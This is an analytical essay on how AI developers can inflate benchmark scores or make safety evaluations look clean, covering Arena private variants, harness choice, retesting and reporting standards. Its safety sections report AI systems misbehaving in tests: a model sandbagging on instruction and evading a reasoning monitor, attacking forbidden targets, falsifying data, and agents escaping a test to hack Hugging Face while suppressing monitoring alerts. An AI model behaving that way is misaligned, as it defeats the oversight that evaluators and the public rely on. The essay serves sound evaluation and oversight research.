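Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests them on 200 questions. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it can therefore expect to report about 65% for a model that is no better than the other nine.

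This calculation assumes that the ten scores are independent, as they would be if each version answered its own random set of questions. In practice, all ten would answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the others. Suppose all ten versions always get 100 of the questions right and 60 wrong, and have an even chance on each of the remaining 40. Each still averages 60%, but luck now affects only those 40 questions. The standard error between versions falls to 1.6 points, and the best of the ten averages about 62.4%.

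More generally, the gain shrinks as the correlation between the scores increases:

| Correlation between the ten scores | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.3% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% |
| 0.8 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 60.0% |

Even with a shared set of questions, scores depend partly on which questions happened to be included. If those questions suit this family of models, all ten scores will be too high. But the developer can't increase that error by choosing among the ten, because it affects them all equally.

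Real versions also differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies average 60% and vary about as much as the original, independent scores varied by luck. The best of ten will then score 67.5% on average, but its true accuracy will average about 63.8%. Half of the apparent gain comes from finding a better model, and the other half would disappear on a fresh test. A reader who sees only the 67.5% can't tell how much of it is luck.

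### Choosing which datasets to report

Researchers worried about this kind of selection before language models became popular. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) showed how much better a researcher could make a method look by choosing which datasets to report. Their archive contained 85 datasets of sequential measurements, such as heartbeat recordings, that researchers used to test classification methods. They invented a deliberately silly method that discarded the first quarter of every sequence and compared the rest.

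They then wrote a mock report in which the silly new method beat a standard one on all twenty datasets shown. The numbers were all true, but they had selected the datasets, a practice Babbage called "cooking". On the full archive, counting a win as an improvement of at least one percentage point, the method won on only 19 datasets and lost or drew on 66.

For several years, the archive's managers had asked users to pledge informally to test on every dataset. Some users tested on only a few anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspected that some of them avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice. They accepted good reasons for using a subset, and praised researchers who had openly chosen 17 smaller datasets because their method was slow. Lack of space was a poor excuse, since one small graph can show the results for the whole archive.

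Reporting more datasets doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) proved that a researcher with enough datasets can make a useless method look significantly better even while reporting nearly half of them. Suppose the method makes no difference on average, and the researcher reports the best ten results out of twenty. Their average would typically have a p-value of about 0.008. If she reports the best fifty out of a hundred, the p-value falls to about one in a hundred million, because the test treats the selected results as a fair sample.

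Komiyama and Maehara proposed that an inspector test a researcher's method on additional datasets and check whether the published results look too good. The inspector doesn't need to know how many results the researcher hid. The check also works for AI models, as long as outsiders can run the same model in the same way.

A poorly chosen baseline can mislead readers just as much. Dau and colleagues argued that, for many of the hundreds of papers claiming to beat the standard method in their field, changing one line of the standard method's code could have produced the same improvement. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on reproducibility in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024). They observed that in much of the machine learning literature, a method is called "better" because it has more bold numbers in a table. Without a measure of chance variation,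 readers can't tell whether those numbers reflect a better method or a lucky run.

### Llama 4 and the private variants

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena or Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a strength and assumes that its chance of beating an opponent is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of the time. A 100-point lead on the leaderboard means winning about 64% of the time.

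In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its launch statement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, reported a score of 1417 on the Arena leaderboard for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. After users noticed that the two behaved differently, the leaderboard's operators added the public version. It ranked 32nd, according to an X post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

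In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel answered that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The leaderboard's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done.

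Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta had not told readers the score didn't apply to the model they could download, which was the fact they most needed. The psychologist would be doing something equivalent if she tested a course of breathing exercises with a personal coach, then used the result to advertise a recording that she sells without the coach.

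Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on the benchmark questions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true". Training on the questions would be more like leaking an exam than like optional stopping or selective reporting.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his statement also reflected badly on a company where he had held a senior post. It doesn't support the accusation about training on test questions.

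Reporting scores from different versions of a model on different benchmarks can describe a system that doesn't exist. Suppose one version scores 70% on mathematics and 50% on conversation, while another scores 50% and 70%. If the developer publishes 70% for both under one name, both scores are accurate, but no user can get a model that achieves both. This is worse than choosing the better version and reporting all its scores, because retesting any single version would not reproduce the published combination.

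The Llama 4 episode also drew attention to private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena votes and identified anonymous models that companies had entered before release. It counted 27 from Meta in the month before Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 with the image leaderboard included. Companies could see how their variants performed and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped.

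Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not show that Meta chose its experimental version because it had scored highest. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that their investigation began when they thought one of Cohere's models was getting too few votes.

### How much private testing helps

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% confidence intervals were about 21 points either way, so a gap of 17 points or more between identical models would occur about a quarter of the time.

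They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which did well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. A gap that large is harder to explain by chance, so one version was probably better at pleasing Arena's voters.

Singh and colleagues also simulated a company that tests many variants and publishes the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main discussion. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants should increase the gain.

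Arena, replying for the leaderboard, rejected the larger figure. It said that the gain in the plotted simulation was determined by the spread of the score distribution, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points for a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes. It also argued that the gap between the copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped.

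The two sides' evidence about luck is more compatible than their dispute suggests. If 27 identical models each had a confidence interval as wide as Cohere's, the top scorer's rating would be about 21 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes each, the intervals would be narrower and this error smaller. A model with an 11-point lead would win only about 51.6% of the time, but that lead could still move it up several places where scores are close together.

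The rest of the disagreement is about real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, separates luck from the benefit of finding a better model, and treats helping companies find their best model as part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good defence of using the leaderboard as development data, but a weaker one of publishing the winner's score from the same votes that selected it, because the same score is then used both to choose the model and as its final test.

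A real improvement on the leaderboard may also be narrow. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three otherwise identical models on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Against a fixed opponent, their win rates on a set of Arena-style prompts were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On a separate test of general knowledge, the model trained without Arena data scored 66.5% and the other two scored slightly lower. Arena objected that an AI judge had assessed the responses, so the experiment didn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. But it shows how a model can improve on one kind of test without improving generally, which matters to anyone who treats the Arena ranking as a measure of overall ability.

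Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any company could test variants if it had capacity, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in the period they studied, and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be true, because a policy open to every company still favours those that know about it and have many models to test.

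In an early response, the operators stressed that they published a score only for the model a company released. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the choice among variants. A company that releases its best-scoring variant complies with that rule while hiding the other 26 scores. With those scores, readers could see how many variants the company had tried and whether its models were usually that good.

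Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every private score and limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. The operators' leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025) instead allows all developers to test several variants and marks a released model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, although the operators had earlier proposed 2,000.

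New votes gradually remove the luck in the winner's score. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point exaggeration to about 7 points. New votes don't reveal the dropped variants or correct for tuning a model to Arena's voters. But they solve the statistical problem while exposing less of a company's unfinished work, which is probably why the operators preferred them.

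The policy also contains a stopping rule. The operators collect votes until a model has at least 1,000 and its rating stabilises, or until its developer withdraws it. Waiting for a stable rating is fairly harmless, because a bad score can stabilise as easily as a good one. Withdrawal could be more of a problem if the developer can guess how its model is doing, since it could then withdraw weak variants early and leave promising ones running.

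### One model under two harnesses

A developer's choice of harness can affect a model's score far more than luck does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI model must work out for itself. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and summarised long conversations.

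OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, replied that its standard set-up allows fair comparisons because it has no special settings for any company. Both arguments are reasonable, because a buyer wants to know what a model can do with its maker's tools, while someone comparing models wants every model tested under the same conditions.

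When OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, ARC Prize published results for both set-ups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

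ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows because ARC Prize chose the best result for each harness. At maximum effort, the adapter score is 98.6% and the other is 62.7%, so changing the harness added about 36 points. Choosing the best row instead of the maximum-effort run added only 1.3 points to the adapter score. If ARC Prize had published only the 99.9%, readers could not have known that the result depended heavily on the harness and very little on the level of effort.

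This differs from p-hacking because the psychologist's best outcome was probably a fluke, whereas the model really can complete almost every game with the adapter. The 99.9% is a sound measurement of that combination of model and software. It misleads only if someone presents it as the model's score under the standard conditions or compares it with a score from a different harness.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how journalists compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admitted making the same mistake. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still much higher than Sol. OpenAI had also announced the 99.9% score in its launch post.

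The full table also shows that, with the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The headline scores don't show this difference. It could be chance or a real quirk of how the model uses its notes, and the table has no margins of error to help a reader decide. Repeating those two runs and publishing every result could settle the question, but each run on this harness costs about $40,000 to $50,000, so few outsiders could afford to check.

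## Safety evaluations, where the developer hopes to find nothing

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can or will do something dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a virus or attacking computers it was told to leave alone. The psychologist wanted her breathing exercises to work, so she was tempted towards a false positive. A developer that wants to release a model is tempted towards a false negative, or Type II error, because it gains if a test misses a real danger. Drug companies face the same temptation when they look for side effects.

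When a developer hopes to find nothing, different reporting habits should worry a reader. Publishing the best of ten benchmark runs exaggerates what a model can do, but publishing the most dangerous of ten answers is cautious, because an attacker can also try ten times. The usual 5% threshold limits how often a test finds a danger that doesn't exist, but not how often it misses a real one, which is the more important error here.

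A developer can make a dangerous system look safe by running few trials, stopping while the results are still clean, retesting until they are clean, or making little effort to bring out the dangerous behaviour.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 chances to do something dangerous and it never does. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%.

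| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model failing 2% of the time passes | Chance that a model failing 0.5% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost zero | 0.7% |

Even a low bound may not be reassuring if many people use the model. A model that fails 0.3% of the time will fail 3,000 times in a million relevant requests.

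The formula also assumes that each trial is a separate chance to fail. If the developer runs ten scenarios ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the hundred runs count as only ten trials. The upper bound is then about 26%, not 3%.

A developer that plans 300 trials but stops at 50 because nothing has gone wrong raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 6%. Readers can work this out if they know there were only 50 trials, but not if they learn only that the model passed. Stopping early after a failure doesn't make the test easier to pass. If the developer requires 300 clean trials and ends the test at the first failure, a model that fails 1% of the time still has only a 5% chance of passing.

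### Retesting until the model passes

A model that fails 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of completing a 100-trial test without a failure. If the developer runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 76%. The developer could then publish that test alone and truthfully report 100 trials without a failure. The full thousand trials would contain about 20 failures on average.

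The developer doesn't even need to finish the tests that go badly. If it abandons each one at the first failure and starts again, it is certain to get 100 clean trials in a row eventually, and with the same model this takes about 330 trials on average.

Retesting is legitimate when the developer has really changed the model. Suppose extra training lowers the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%. The earlier failures no longer describe the current model, which has a 61% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. A clean retest is about 4.6 times as likely if the fix worked as if it did nothing, so it is useful evidence that the fix worked. But a developer that tries ten useless fixes and retests after each has a 76% chance of at least one clean result, the same as if it had tested an unchanged model ten times. The developer should therefore report how many rounds it ran and what it changed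 between them.

A fix can also be too narrow. A model trained on the exact prompts it failed may pass those and fail slightly different ones, so the retest needs new prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report that OpenAI published with the model and that includes its evaluation results, describes two such precautions. OpenAI built several of its tests after it had finished training Astra. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data.

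### Low scores from weak tests

More trials don't help if the test never gives the model a proper chance to do harm. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get the model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A developer that wants a high benchmark score has good reason to elicit thoroughly, but in a safety evaluation it can get the result it wants, which is no sign of harm, by putting in less effort.

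Refusals create a similar problem. If a model declines to answer a question about pathogens, the tester learns little about whether it knows the answer, and a user may later find a way around the refusal. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of concern. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI reported both figures and used the higher one in its assessment. Reporting only the 63% would have been accurate but would have misled readers about how much the model might know.

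A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model checked Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging.

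### A trial that reported its null result

Benchmarks can't show how much a model helps a beginner with physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that simulate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

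The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.759). A developer could have announced from this result that AI models give novices no help.

That would have been falsely reassuring, because the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. They calculated, and stated plainly, that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds because so few people finished.

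Hong and colleagues then combined results from all five tasks in an unplanned Bayesian analysis. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They called this analysis "post-hoc" in the abstract and in the section heading. A developer would have benefited from leaving it out, and someone who wanted to warn about AI from presenting it as the planned result. Because it is labeled, readers can treat it as a reason for further research.

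The cell-culture result could also have been reported selectively. On that task, 69% of participants with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues kept the analysis of all participants as the main one. They didn't correct for testing four tasks separately, arguing that each measures a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would be significant.

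Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial and later registered a detailed statistical plan, before the analysts knew which group each participant belonged to. They also disclosed their changes. They replaced the planned significance test because it is unreliable when very few people succeed. After the study ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants so little DNA. They were still blinded at that point, so although such a late change looks suspicious, they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

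The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The industry would presumably have preferred a simple finding of no effect, which the paper doesn't report.

The trial is also dated, and its elicitation was weak. The models are from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image for advice. Such limited use may be realistic for novices, but Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst a frontier model could do.

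### Bad news in the Astra system card

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published on the day of Astra's release, lists the model's decreased monitorability as one of its seven main points. This means that people or other models are less able to detect misbehaviour by watching what Astra does and reading its reasoning.

The system card reports that OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their chain of thought, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters. In reasoning of around 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra managed this 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could use that control to hide something. The card also reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing any reasoning. Astra had a 50%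 success rate on problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol had the same rate on problems that would take under 4 minutes.

In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide. Astra wrote less, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

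Safety results are weaker evidence when a model is harder to monitor. If a monitor catches only one failure in ten, 1,000 trials without an alarm put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%, rather than the 0.3% that a perfect monitor would give. In one of OpenAI's most encouraging findings, from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks by reading the chain of thought, so some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less there, although Astra also did better on other tests that measured its actions directly.

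Astra also seemed to know more often that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that it mentioned being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning effort. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in those runs was probably below 0.015%. But Apollo had only three days and thought the low rates gave little evidence either way about Astra's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Many trials can measure behaviour in a test precisely without showing how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

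AISI's results show why the number of trials matters. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. At that rate, a test of 100 samples would have had about a 67% chance of finding no attacks.

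OpenAI gives run counts for only some of its own tests. In a test built after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort and Astra never did. The text doesn't include the number of runs, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's true rate. OpenAI does warn that a rate of zero in this test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

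OpenAI expanded its warnings about such results on 9 September, according to the card's change log. The log also records that OpenAI corrected scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had configured the test wrongly, and that it removed a chart "to reduce confusion". Keeping the old chart available would have been better, since readers can't judge that explanation without seeing the chart.

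The disclosure did not satisfy everyone. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm about Astra's looped design. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was quite confident the architecture had not caused Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Publishing the bad news still let outsiders argue about what to do next.

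### Late and missing reports

Developers sometimes release a model without a system card for readers to examine. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card (another name for a system card) some weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

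Google's explanation is weak, because calling a release experimental doesn't reduce what the public can do with the model. OpenAI's is better if the company had already tested and released a more capable model with similar safeguards. But OpenAI could have said so in a one-page report, with a few scores to support the comparison. A late report is also less useful than an identical one published on time, because outsiders can no longer object before the release.

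### Withholding details without hiding the result

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a safety evaluation secret. A list of successful jailbreaks would help people attack the model, and a full answer to a question about modifying a pathogen could be dangerous in itself. Publishing the questions can also contaminate the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

Despite these reasons, a developer can normally disclose how many questions it asked, how many times it ran the test, what score would have worried it, and what score the model got. OpenAI has never published the 60 questions on laboratory knowledge, but it published the number of questions, both scores and the threshold. In the rare cases where an exact score might attract people looking for a dangerous model, the developer could report only whether the model crossed the threshold.

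When a developer can't publish sensitive details of an evaluation, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving them to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the developer's report. The third party should receive every run, since a developer could otherwise show it only a run that found nothing. If it also receives the plan and the threshold before testing begins, it can confirm that the developer didn't choose them to fit the result. Developers already share many details with such bodies privately, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes, so a public statement would often add little work.

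An outside body can also hold the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme will start with models that handle images as well as text. Using unseen data protects against contamination, though a developer could still mislead readers by publicising only its favourable results.

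### Reporting standards

STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts, including some at AI companies. A report gets one point for each of the 28 criteria it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Several criteria address ways that a test can wrongly find no danger.

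| Risk | What a developer should report under STREAM |
|---|---|
| Few trials | The number of questions and runs, with a measure of uncertainty |
| A threshold chosen to fit the score | Which scores would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Weak elicitation | Prompts, tools, sampling methods and limits on computing resources |
| Testing only a protected model | The exact version tested, which safeguards were active, and any attempts to get around them |
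| Reporting only the mildest result | Suitable summary scores, usually the average and the maximum, and results under other test conditions |

The rule about thresholds is especially useful. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would only mean more testing was needed. A developer that sets its threshold after seeing a score of 65% could choose 70% and count the score as strong evidence against that ability.

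STREAM's elicitation criteria would expose vague reporting. In the Astra card, OpenAI introduces its capability tests by saying it "tested a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". That sentence alone would not earn even half a point, because STREAM requires a list of the methods used in each evaluation. (Scaffolding is another name for a harness.)

STREAM doesn't explicitly require a developer to list every abandoned run. A developer could state the number of runs behind a published average without mentioning an earlier set that went badly. Adding a criterion that developers count every attempt on each version of the model would close this gap. The standard also grades only the report, so a developer can score well by describing a poor test accurately. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and say nobody should use the score to judge whether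 a model is safe.

Government guidance has concentrated on benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, that aims to make such tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft focuses on capabilities, though NIST says many of its practices also apply to other properties of a model. Researchers at Princeton urged NIST to broaden the draft, arguing that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Reliability matters for safety because a model with an excellent average score can still fail dangerously once in a few hundred attempts. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, offers statistical methods for measuring uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrates them on 22 models.

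AISI has published guidance on elicitation, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as one of the partial standards that STREAM brings together. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, covers running automated tests but not interpreting results or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. AISI's test of Astra, with its 60 attacks in 499 samples, involved those problems.

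## Which rules bind AI developers, and whether research norms fit

Suppose the psychologist leaves her university for a company that sells an AI system that coaches students through breathing exercises. She measures the same five things as before, and again only heart rate improves. The company reports the heart-rate result in its system card and leaves out the other four. The omission misleads readers just as it did in her paper, but a complaint about research misconduct would probably fail because no integrity committee has authority over the company.

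### Who the integrity codes cover

American misconduct rules are tied to federal funding. The Public Health Service rule applies to institutions that apply for or receive its research funds, so a company with such a grant has to investigate misconduct in the work the grant supports. AI developers usually pay for their own evaluations, so those evaluations fall outside the rule. The European Code applies to companies in much the same way, through research grants.

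The Dutch code binds the institutions that adopt it. Academies, universities, hospitals and research institutes wrote it, but NWO-I notes that private businesses can subscribe too. No leading AI developer is known to have done so. If one did, it would have to apply the code and investigate itself, and LOWI could not review its decisions. ENRIO explains that LOWI advises only on its own member organisations, and signing the code does not make a company a member.

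The code can still affect companies that work with Dutch universities. A university researcher may join a project with a partner that hasn't adopted this code or a comparable one only if she is confident enough that her own part can comply with the code and expects the joint results to meet generally accepted principles of integrity. She would find it hard to justify that confidence if the company insisted on a right to veto unwelcome results.

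### Conferences and journals

Company researchers publish many papers, and they must follow the same conference and journal rules as other authors. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics that forbids members to falsify data or make deliberately misleading claims. The ACM also applies its publication policies to every author, regardless of employer, and can ban authors who violate them from its publications.

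NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. They must say whether they report error bars, and whether the whole project used more computing power than the published experiments, for example on failed runs. The second question nearly covers unreported results, but authors can disclose that they used ten times as much computing power without saying what the extra runs showed. Answering "no" to a question is also not in itself a reason for rejection.

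These rules have two gaps. A journal that suspects misconduct normally asks the author's institution to investigate, and a company researcher's institution is the company. More importantly, the rules don't cover a system card that a developer publishes only on its own website, because the developer hasn't submitted it to a journal or conference. The same table of results can therefore be subject to different rules depending on where it is published.

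### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer law. To show that a company has deceived people, it must identify a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so its task is much easier than an American misconduct committee's.

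In 2025 the FTC used this power against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, because the company had trained the model to classify academic writing. The FTC ordered the company not to make such claims without reliable evidence. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the FTC was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

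California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which the company's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he sued under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

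Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that he is seeking $2,500 per violation, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet tested the allegations.

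The lawsuit mainly concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it promised about them, not which scores it published. But if the court finds the promises deceptive, it will have treated a developer's description of its own testing like any other business claim. A developer that describes a hundred clean trials and conceals nine failed attempts could then also be found deceptive, at least if customers relied on the claim.

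Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that he cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. Universities face the same problem if they punish a researcher who admits to extra looks at her data. A court could reduce this deterrent to publishing by holding OpenAI responsible for false assurances and dangerous conduct while giving it credit for disclosing them.

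### Half-truths told to investors

Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) separately protects investors. In connection with buying or selling securities, it prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make a statement misleading. The US Supreme Court addressed the scope of the ban on omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

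Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit of 0.5% on the sulphur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%. An investor, Moab, sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that failing to do so was enough to support a claim.

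The Court unanimously disagreed, because the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out critical information. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

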